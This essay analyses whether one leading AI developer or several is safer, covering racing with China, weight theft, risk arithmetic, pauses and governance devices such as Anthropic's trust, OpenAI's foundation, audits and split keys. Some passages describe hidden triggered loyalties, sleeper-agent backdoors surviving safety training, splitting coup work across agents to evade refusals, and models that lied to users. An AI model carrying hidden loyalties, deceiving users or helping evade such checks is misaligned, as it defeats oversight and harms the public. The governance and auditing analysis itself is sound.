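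Merging the projects would reduce racing between them. The gain would probably be smaller than it looks, since teams inside one project can also race and a government can use regulation to restrain several companies. Rival companies also have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and build safer products for customers who can tell the difference.

The hope about customers now looks less justified. A commenter later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. One of the pair agreed and had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. So even the best-known argument against a single project doesn't favour having as many projects as possible.

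Competition for recruits, as well as for customers, can improve safety. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledged that being ahead gives Anthropic more of this influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the tradeoff is a bad one, because the practices are still woefully inadequate and a company can set an example from second place. This influence also requires close competitors, since recruits can pressure companies this way only while there is more than one they would want to work for. That is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to defend a large lead.

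### Would China slow down?

A bigger American lead should reduce racing with China, since a country far ahead has time to stop and test. Pooling all the West's computing power would presumably speed up its research and enlarge the lead. But Davidson and Hadshar expected China to respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. They also noted that if a government builds a national project to beat China, its officials will find it hard to announce a year's delay for testing, however large their lead.

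A single project might not be faster. One commenter blamed centralisation for slow progress in nuclear fusion, saying that supporters of one reactor design won most of the government funding for about half a century. Other commenters disputed this history. If the analogy holds, centralising would shrink the lead over China but give everybody more time to solve alignment. One of the pair thought this was a reasonable point in favour of centralising, but bureaucracy is a poor way to buy time if it also slows down safety research.

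Some of these drawbacks wouldn't apply to a cooperative leader that was simply a successful company. China's government would have less reason to see its success as a sign that the United States intended to dominate. But this difference might not last long once officials began to treat the company as a national asset, as they probably would.

### Is one secret easier to keep?

If three projects have equally capable models, a thief needs to steal from only one. A commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If three projects were each as well defended, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If dividing its effort lowered the thief's chance at each project to 33%, the overall chance would still be 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance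 at each would have to fall to about 21%.

Davidson and Hadshar accepted that a single project would probably be better defended. But they argued that security only needs to be good enough, and thought the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. They also argued that a single project would attract heavier and earlier attacks, and might be larger than the projects it replaced combined. For example, if three laboratories with 100 employees each became one with 1,000, there would be more people to bribe.

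Another commenter objected to comparing the projects on the same date, because a single project would be further along by then and so a more attractive target for theft. Compared at the same level of ability, the single project looks safer, because thieves would want its model about as much as any other and would find it harder to steal. The reply was that China would conclude from the mere existence of a national project that AGI was the one thing that mattered. Both points seem right, but they support opposite conclusions, and nobody has measured either effect.

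On balance, the security argument favours having fewer projects, though not necessarily one. A large lead also makes a single security failure more harmful. If three companies are level, stealing from one only brings the thief level with them, but stealing from a leader two years ahead gives the thief the same lead over everyone else, along with any dangerous abilities the leader was holding back.

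### What is lost with the competitors

Shutting down or outrunning the other developers removes an important check on the leader. Davidson and Hadshar emphasise that rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, such as hidden loyalties. Competition also makes companies sell their best systems soon and cheaply, so a leader without competitors would be freer to keep its best systems for itself. Because a government has limited attention to give AI companies, it would also be more closely entangled with one than with five.

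Good design could reduce these problems, but Davidson and Hadshar hadn't seen a design that looked nearly strong enough. A company can drop a policy much more easily than it can ignore its competitors.

The argument about access concerns the period when one group can do almost anything and everyone else is still using last year's model. One commenter was unmoved by it because people can wait a few more years for wonderful technology. That would answer a complaint about impatience, but it doesn't address what the leading group could do in the meantime.

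### One bad apple or one good one

The original essay did not include the urn argument. Hadshar replied that having more projects also means more attempts to solve alignment, and that she worried more about one misaligned system with no competition than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson suggested that perhaps "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible company could find an alignment method that works and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that all the others change course.

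To illustrate the disagreement, suppose each developer has a 40% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that all succeed is 0.4⁵, about 1%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, about 92%. Five developers would therefore almost certainly lead to catastrophe if a single misaligned system is enough to ruin everything, but they would be much safer than one developer if a single aligned system is enough to protect everyone.

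A lot depends on whether attack is easier than defence. The commenter thought it was, because people are fragile, care about their families and give in to threats, and because new weapons such as engineered viruses seem to favour the attacker. Davidson guessed that the good apple would win comfortably with the AI abilities of his time and for some years after, but this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that end the world. That is a large concession, because the whole argument is about superintelligence.

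The developers' chances aren't really independent, though, because they use similar methods, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If their systems would all turn out aligned or all misaligned, the answer is 40% whether there is one developer or five. Assuming independence therefore makes several developers look worse than they are in the urn argument and better than they are in the good apple argument.

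### Putting numbers on the choice

This argument is more about how much the danger changes with the number of developers than about how dangerous AI is, though people often treat it as the latter. A simple model with invented figures shows this. Suppose one careful leader would bring a 10% risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control away from people. If there is no takeover, there is a 15% risk that the people in charge lastingly abuse their power. Several regulated developers would be harder to hold back, so they would bring a 15% takeover risk but only a 5% risk of abuse.

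Count a takeover as a loss of 1, and let *v* be how bad lasting abuse is by comparison. The expected losses are:

- one careful leader: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 × *v* = 0.10 + 0.135*v*
- several regulated developers: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 × *v* = 0.15 + 0.0425*v*

If abuse is as bad as takeover, *v* is 1 and the loss is 0.235 with the leader and 0.193 with several developers, so several developers are better. The losses are equal when 0.0925*v* = 0.05, or *v* is about 0.54, and the leader is better below that. The table shows how easily other changes reverse the ranking.

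| Assumption changed | One leader | Several developers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.193 | Several |
| Abuse is half as bad as takeover | 0.168 | 0.171 | Leader, barely |
| Several developers have the same 10% takeover risk as the leader | 0.235 | 0.145 | Several |
| Several developers have a 30% takeover risk | 0.235 | 0.335 | Leader |
| The leader's risk of abuse is only 5% | 0.145 | 0.193 | Leader |

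People disagree about all of these inputs. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of disaster from misalignment below 10% and thought centralising wouldn't reduce takeover risk much, so they belong near the third row. They acknowledged that they hadn't modelled the trade-off. A commenter thought the essay's argument depended on that low estimate, since it hardly matters which people hold power if an AI will take it from them. Many experts would give a higher figure. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

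The commenter is right that a high takeover risk can reverse the conclusion, but only if competition adds to that risk. In the first row, having several developers makes takeover one and a half times as likely. If that ratio stays fixed, having a single leader is better once the leader's own takeover risk exceeds about 17%. If competition always adds just five percentage points, the threshold rises to about 52%. The urn commenter presumably expects something closer to the fixed ratio. Davidson and Hadshar replied that even with a much higher estimate of takeover risk, centralising might backfire by provoking a worse race with China.

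The value of *v* is partly a moral question. The same commenter would rather have almost any group of people in charge than lose control to AI. Someone replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction, which would put *v* above 1. Herd expects a dictator with secure power to become kinder, and anyone who agrees would lower their estimate of the leader's risk of abuse rather than *v*.

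The last row matters most for a cooperative leader, because good faith is supposed to lower the leader's risk of abuse. With the other inputs unchanged, the leader is the better option if that risk is below about 10%. A risk that low isn't absurd for the founders, but it is harder to believe for all their successors, because small yearly risks add up quickly. Davidson and Hadshar's doubts about the available safeguards are another reason to question it. Another commenter stopped weighing the benefits of a national project after considering who would run it. They expected President Trump to appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers or care about them, in which case the project would be a single leader but not a cooperative one.

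The model also omits several factors, such as terrorists, stolen weights and the chance that an autocracy wins the race. In the first row the two choices differ by only about 0.04, so if having a single leader cut the chance of an equally bad autocratic victory by five percentage points, it would be the better choice. But a mistake in favour of several developers is easier to correct, because a government could merge five companies in an emergency, while nobody could break up a leader with a decisive strategic advantage.

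I'd treat the choice as close on these numbers, with reversibility as the best reason to lean towards several developers.

### What 272 experts thought

The nearest thing to a measurement of these risks is a survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in subjects they knew. For each risk, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

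| Risk | If companies and governments carry on as usual | With practical, affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

When the experts could each pick three risks as top concerns, 23.5% included centralised power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The two lower rows are relevant to the choice between one developer and several. The experts thought practical precautions would more than halve the risk from competition but reduce the risk from centralised power by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues point out that larger risks generally have more room to fall, but the experts expected the risk from competition to fall further even though it was the smaller of the two. One expert wrote that power centralisation might be the hardest risk to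 reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. This is consistent with the view that several competing developers are easier to regulate than a single dominant one.

These estimates are fairly weak support. Nobody asked the experts about a careful developer with a large lead, and their category of centralised power included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could happen with five companies as easily as with one. The estimates are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 25% for centralised power under business as usual. People who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried, and experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The figures are best read as a ranking of worries, with concentrated power roughly level with racing.

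### Slowing down together

If the main benefit of a leader is time, an agreement among developers might provide it without a leader. Under Amodei's September plan, companies would first accept embedded evaluators. Democracies and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

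Under an agreement like this, a careful company could stop to test its models without falling behind. China is a smaller obstacle than it seems. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. People cite that lead as a reason to hurry, but it would leave time for a delay.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but asks who would be in charge of slowing it. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. His suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on everyone's speed tends to keep the companies in their current order, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were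 also near the front, both responded favourably. A limit set by a government would be much less like a cartel, and Amodei does say that some of the coordination would need government support.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but said they were locked in a race to make them more powerful (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he called on safety-minded staff to resign. He rejects both the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.

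Bengio in effect denies that a cooperative leader exists, at least for now. If he is right, neither one careful leader nor several regulated developers is an available option. His advice is also risky, because a company may become less careful when its most careful employees leave. He acknowledges that there are real reasons to stay, but those employees also help the company go faster and look responsible. He would rather have them at places like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October.

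### Stopping altogether

Critics say that supporters of one project and supporters of several both argue over who should build superintelligence and forget that people could decide not to build it. The simplest option is to ban it until somebody can show how to make it safe. The ban would probably have to start well before superintelligence is reached, because an intelligence explosion might take AI the rest of the way very quickly.

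Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely. The benefits are a serious consideration, and he has a personal reason to care about them, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A ban on new and more powerful models would leave existing ones in use, but it would delay some cures, and people would die in the meantime.

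His worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against a ban that only democracies obey. It is weaker against a ban that covers everybody, and Anthropic's own research suggests how governments might enforce one. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If export controls can use this bottleneck to hold back China's developers, a treaty could use it to hold back everyone's. But Anthropic also complains that Chinese companies keep finding ways round the controls, and both Chinese and American companies would have the same incentive to evade a treaty.

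Enforcing a ban would take power too. Inspectors would have to be able to enter datacentres, count chips and shut down forbidden training runs. The urn commenter thought any rules strict enough to work amounted to centralisation, because one body would decide who could train which models. Davidson preferred to keep "centralisation" for a single project with sole control of the technology. The distinction is useful because an agency that can only block training runs is much less dangerous than a developer with a superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites all over the world, but it has no bomb and couldn't rule anybody.

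The ban would stop being harmless if the enforcers exempted themselves. A government might reasonably claim it needed the best AI to catch people who broke the ban, and it would then have the monopoly the ban was supposed to prevent. Bengio recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control but proposed to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. A leading developer or its government would face the same suspicion if it asked everyone else to stop first.

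The other danger grows the longer a ban lasts. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods and hardware halve that number every year. After three years it takes 12,500 chips, which still means a large datacentre that inspectors could find. After ten years it takes about 100, which would fit in a university basement. Enforcing the ban would then require surveillance of a great many ordinary businesses and laboratories, and whoever ran it could easily keep that power after the surveillance had served its purpose. A halt of a few years wouldn't need nearly as much surveillance, but governments would have to agree in advance how to end it, because a developer that restarted six months before the others would get the head start that the halt had prevented.

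## Arrangements meant to keep a leading developer answerable

A six-month lead would be less alarming if other people could still stop the developer that had it. Companies, lawyers and researchers have proposed many ways to make that possible, from independent trusts to international consortia. Most of these would work well enough on an ordinary company, but it is unclear whether anyone could still enforce them against an AI developer that had become much stronger than everyone else.

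Suppose a contract requires the developer to give a regulator its newest model within a week. Today, if the developer refused, a court could fine it and the police could eventually enter its offices. If the developer's AI ran the court's computers and the police force's drones, nobody could enforce the contract. But a regulator that already had a working copy of the model wouldn't need a court's help to keep it. Arrangements hold up better against such a developer if they give other people something useful early, rather than a right to ask for it later.

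### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Outsiders learned much more about who controls Anthropic when it decided to sell shares to the public, because American law requires a company to explain its voting rights to buyers. It filed its papers on October 26, 2026, and announced on November 20 that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

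| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
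| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |

The board has seven seats. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, fills four of them, and the general vote fills the other three. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they can decide those three seats by themselves, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

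This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners, which was the main purpose, but it does less to protect other people from Anthropic. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They have to notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a trustee. Because the trust controls most of the board, stock exchange rules excuse Anthropic from keeping that committee independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it lets one of the people the trust is supposed to watch hear about new trustees before they are appointed.

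It has been hard to find out who can override Anthropic's trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written in early October, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override it, and guessed that the mechanism was in the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public. Anthropic had written in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque four days before Anthropic filed its S-1. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to use the employees' shares as a tie-breaker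 on some corporate issues.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when the staff don't side with them. According to the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But they get advance warning of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and could ask their directors to object.

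The trust's right to choose most of the directors gives it a majority only if it fills its seats. One of its four seats fell vacant in May 2026, and the trust still hadn't filled it in early October. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In October its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. The complaint is fair if the danger is misalignment but weaker if it is concentration of power, since a former central banker knows a good deal about institutions whose leaders have to resist pressure from the people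 who appointed them.

The founders' share is meant to end when the founders leave. It lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven belong to the company that owns it. Until then, if most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the A shares. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would then have the most power on the board. This solves part of the succession problem, because no founder can leave the controlling vote to an heir, but the trustees appoint their own successors and have to choose well every time.

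Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors a legal reason to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter as an example. He says Twitter's directors might have distrusted Elon Musk, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused it.

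They could also have accepted, and the public could not have stopped them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need about $2 million in shares. Humanity, the named beneficiary, gets only a yearly account. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses its own progress on five goals, the trust adds a closing commentary, and Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith. But readers who disagree with the assessment have no body to complain to.

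### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's trust is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the business and gained the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

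The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these terms before allowing the restructuring, and OpenAI must give them advance notice of major changes to its governance. OpenAI's arrangement therefore has enforcers that Anthropic's trust lacks. Both officials answer to voters, supervise charities as part of their jobs, and can sue OpenAI without owning shares.

The foundation has limited independence from the company it supervises. At first, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and the terms required a second such director within a year. People who sit on both boards are checking their own decisions. The committee's best-known power is over releases, so a developer that gets most of its strength from using AI internally could largely avoid that check.

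### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI had an earlier version of this structure. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled the company used it to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously doubted that they had the legal power to do so.

The directors held out for less than a week. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Late on November 21 OpenAI announced Altman's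 return, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

The board made mistakes that a better one might have avoided. It gave almost no reasons, so the staff had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, and it hadn't lined up a successor they would accept. Altman didn't win everything either, since he stayed off the board until March 2024, when a law firm's investigation found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct did not require his removal.

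But even a better-prepared OpenAI board would not have controlled the company's staff, cash and computers. A board relies on employees to carry out its decisions, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees refused. The chief executive defeated the board with the staff's support, and a similar coalition can reportedly overrule Anthropic's trust, so Anthropic's rules come close to making that outcome official.

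A threat by 700 employees to resign, like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, would matter much less at a developer with an AI workforce. Whoever the AI obeyed would win a dispute between the board and the chief executive. Forethought's note on world government warns that a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once the company has AGI. But if the AI treated a valid board resolution as final and stopped taking orders from a chief executive the board had dismissed, the directors would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's were.

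### What Claude and ChatGPT should refuse

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In a longer passage, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

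Having the AI refuse to help seize power is a direct attempt to replace the human refusals that are lost when AI replaces human workers. It is also the one arrangement that could grow stronger as the AI takes over more of the work. It should stop an executive who openly orders a coup. It would probably not stop one who splits the work among 3,000 agents, because each agent would see only a small task that doesn't look like a seizure of power, such as drafting a clause for a friendly legislator.

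OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company committed not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Human agency is one of them, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

Each company can rewrite its own text. Anthropic expects to revise the constitution as it learns more. The January version covers only its mainstream, generally available models, so a specialised internal model might follow different rules. The constitution also limits what Claude may do about misconduct by Anthropic. Claude can stop helping, but it must not deceive or sabotage the company or resist retraining, so Anthropic could end a refusal by retraining it.

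This limit makes sense because a model that fought its developers whenever it judged them wicked would be extremely dangerous if it was wrong. But the limit also means that the constitution restrains Anthropic's leaders only while somebody else has a say over retraining.

One remedy is to make it hard for anyone to retrain a model alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that AI systems which do research refuse to help anyone get round security or insert a secret loyalty into another model. A chief executive who wanted an obedient successor to Claude would then need either human engineers, who could refuse or talk to a journalist, or a copy of the model without these refusals. Developers do make such copies, for instance to test what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. One copy in the wrong hands would defeat the scheme, so the report also recommends security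 strong enough to keep senior executives away from them.

### How outsiders could check a model

A constitution describes how a developer wants its model to behave, but people have to test the model to learn whether it does. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. Suppose a model serves the chief executive's interests whenever it sees a trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion. An auditor who sent it a million ordinary prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger.

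Better access helps auditors a great deal. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. This fits the advice in Forethought's report that auditors should study the training data and code as well as the model. However, a few researchers had hidden the objective using 2025 methods, and the report warns that detection could be very difficult if a project is far ahead of the people overseeing it.

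Auditors also need to know that the model they examined is the one the developer uses. They can calculate a digital fingerprint from the model's weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the model running in the datacentre. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters even a single weight. Auditors would have to repeat this check for every new version and trust the equipment that reports the fingerprint, which in practice means putting inspectors in the building.

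A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could shut inspectors out, but an earlier audit might still help. If auditors had confirmed that the current models would refuse to help with a coup, and the developer couldn't build new ones without those models' help, it would have to overcome its own AI before attempting a coup. This protection depends on several conditions, and it would fail if the auditors had missed one model loyal to the developer.

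### Who else has the model

Forethought's report also advises developers to share their best capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. These parties could include a regulator, a legislature's technical staff, the courts and outside researchers. The report recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier.

If a parliament reaches the model over the internet, the developer can cut it off, as Anthropic did to all its customers in one evening when it received the export order in June 2026. A parliament with the weights on its own computers can keep running the model, but it still needs new versions promptly. When research runs *s* times as fast as usual, a copy that arrives *d* months late is *s* × *d* months of ordinary progress behind. A two-month delay hardly matters at the usual speed, but at ten times that speed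 it leaves the parliament 20 months behind, and a copy that old may be no use for checking what a new model is doing.

Sharing the weights also creates more places to steal them from. A sensible compromise might be to give full copies to two or three bodies that can guard them, and supervised access to everyone else. These bodies would need to be independent of one another, or control would still be concentrated in a small group, only slightly larger than before.

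In another design, one project trains the base model, the expensive general system that pretraining produces, and licenses it to several competing firms. They adapt it for hospitals, banks or programmers and sell the results. The large training runs happen in one well-guarded place, with no competitor to race against, but customers can still choose between suppliers. The firms would also employ skilled people who study the base model full time, and would have a commercial reason to complain if the project favored one of them.

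The division was cleaner when pretraining supplied most of a model's ability. Reinforcement learning now adds much of it. Firms that did their own reinforcement learning could race one another at that stage instead, while firms that weren't allowed to would be little more than resellers. The project would also have each new base model before anyone else and could use it internally for as long as it liked. A loyalty hidden in the base model might survive the firms' adaptations. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when shown a trigger and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

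A state could enforce the licences while it was stronger than the project. After that, the firms would depend on the project's goodwill to get the next model, though they could keep using the one they had.

### Needing more than one key

A developer could also require several people to approve its most dangerous actions, such as changing the AI's constitution, copying the weights or giving one person control of thousands of agents. Forethought recommends a version of this rule for armed forces, under which no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

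Software can enforce such a rule by splitting a digital key into pieces, so that the action is impossible until enough holders contribute theirs. Requiring more holders makes abuse harder but also makes it harder to approve legitimate actions. Suppose each holder independently has a 20% chance of going along with an abuse and a 90% chance of being available and willing to approve something legitimate.

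| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes through | Chance that a legitimate action goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two | 4% | 81% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| All of five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five holders stops abuse nearly as well as requiring it from two of two, and almost never blocks honest work. This assumes that the holders decide independently. If the chief executive appoints all five, they may well agree about everything, and the true risk is then close to 20%. Holders would be much more likely to be independent if the company, a court, a legislature, a foreign partner and the employees chose one each.

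A two-person rule can leave out the person at the top, as it does with American nuclear weapons. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, which prevents either from starting a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the officers' job is to confirm that the order is genuine. A two-person rule at an AI developer would have the same gap if it applied only to engineers.

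Split keys remain fairly effective as the developer's lead grows, because the lock doesn't need police to enforce it. But the developer could escape the lock by training a new model on chips it doesn't cover. The rule therefore has to cover large amounts of computing power as well as existing models, and outsiders have to hold some of the keys before the developer stops needing their cooperation.

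### A consortium with an end date

An international project is attractive because several governments might hold those keys. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest how to design one, assuming the first AGI project might end up ruling the world. They hold their recommendations weakly and don't claim they are the best all things considered.

They prefer a government-led project to a private one, because company boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it. They also want several governments to take part, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They would limit membership to democracies, arguing that the United States would probably refuse to give up enough power for a global vote and that pressing for one might lead it to go alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought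 that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

Their other argument for a club of democracies is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number with a say by eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This works if the aim is to include many moral views, since the first few hundred million people will bring most of them. It does little to answer the objection that billions of people would live under a power they never authorised.

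Within the project, countries would have fixed and unequal votes. If every country had an equal vote, each person in about a hundred small states would have at least a hundred times as much say as an American. If votes were instead adjusted as populations changed, advanced AI might let a country multiply its citizens very quickly, with artificial wombs or digital minds, and outvote the rest. Fixed weights prevent that, but MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the weights could become badly out of proportion to population over time.

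Intelsat provides a precedent for making the whole arrangement temporary. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries signed an interim agreement to build a satellite network. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the American member, the company Comsat, began with 61%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 percentage points from its partners, so Comsat couldn't take them alone. The United States still had much the best rockets when it accepted a smaller share of the votes under the permanent agreement that the members then negotiated, which took effect in 1973 and capped each member's share at 40%.

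The United States had a strong reason to cooperate with its partners, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at both ends, and an American network without partners could have connected few such calls. A project with superintelligence might not need its partners for anything. When the interim period ended, the leading member could postpone the talks, and the others would need some way to make it negotiate. They would best secure this at the start, for example by having datacentres placed in several countries and the keys split among them.

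Haydn Belfield uses the F-35 fighter programme as a model for an American-led partnership of allies and companies, but the programme's history suggests that partners may have little leverage. Turkey had invested in the aircraft and made hundreds of its parts, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. An ally that helped fund an AI project without holding the model's weights or keys could also be expelled. The Netherlands and Taiwan would be harder to expel, since a Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company produces most of those chips. Even they might lose leverage once the project's AI could design substitutes.

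The main objection to a consortium, which MacAskill and Hadshar raise themselves, is that it leaves fewer outsiders who could threaten it. If the Dutch join, for example, they can vote against the consortium's decisions as a member, but they can no longer refuse as an outside power to sell it chipmaking equipment. The change helps only if members are willing to oppose one another, and friendly democracies might mostly agree when a decision concerns somebody else.

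They would therefore give outsiders large benefits from AGI and credible reassurance that the project won't violate their sovereignty later. Countries that expect to lose their independence might steal the weights, rush their own unsafe projects or bomb the datacentres. But a coalition that later became too powerful to challenge would face the commitment problem, so it would have to reassure outsiders with things they could keep, such as working defences against cyberattack and models on their own computers.

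### What has to come first

In its report, Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes while seizing power. It still expects them to help, because no leader could unilaterally remove government oversight or rules built into the technology, and some leaders might never think of seizing power without an easy opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people should want such safeguards while they don't know who will end up with the most power. That argument had some force in 2026, since the lead had recently passed from OpenAI to Anthropic and neither could be sure of holding it. It would be much weaker for a developer already two years ahead.

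| Arrangement | Danger it addresses | Who enforces it | Must it come before a decisive lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or foundation that picks directors | Leaders abandoning the company's purpose | Directors, with courts and obedient staff behind them | Yes, and it probably fails afterwards |
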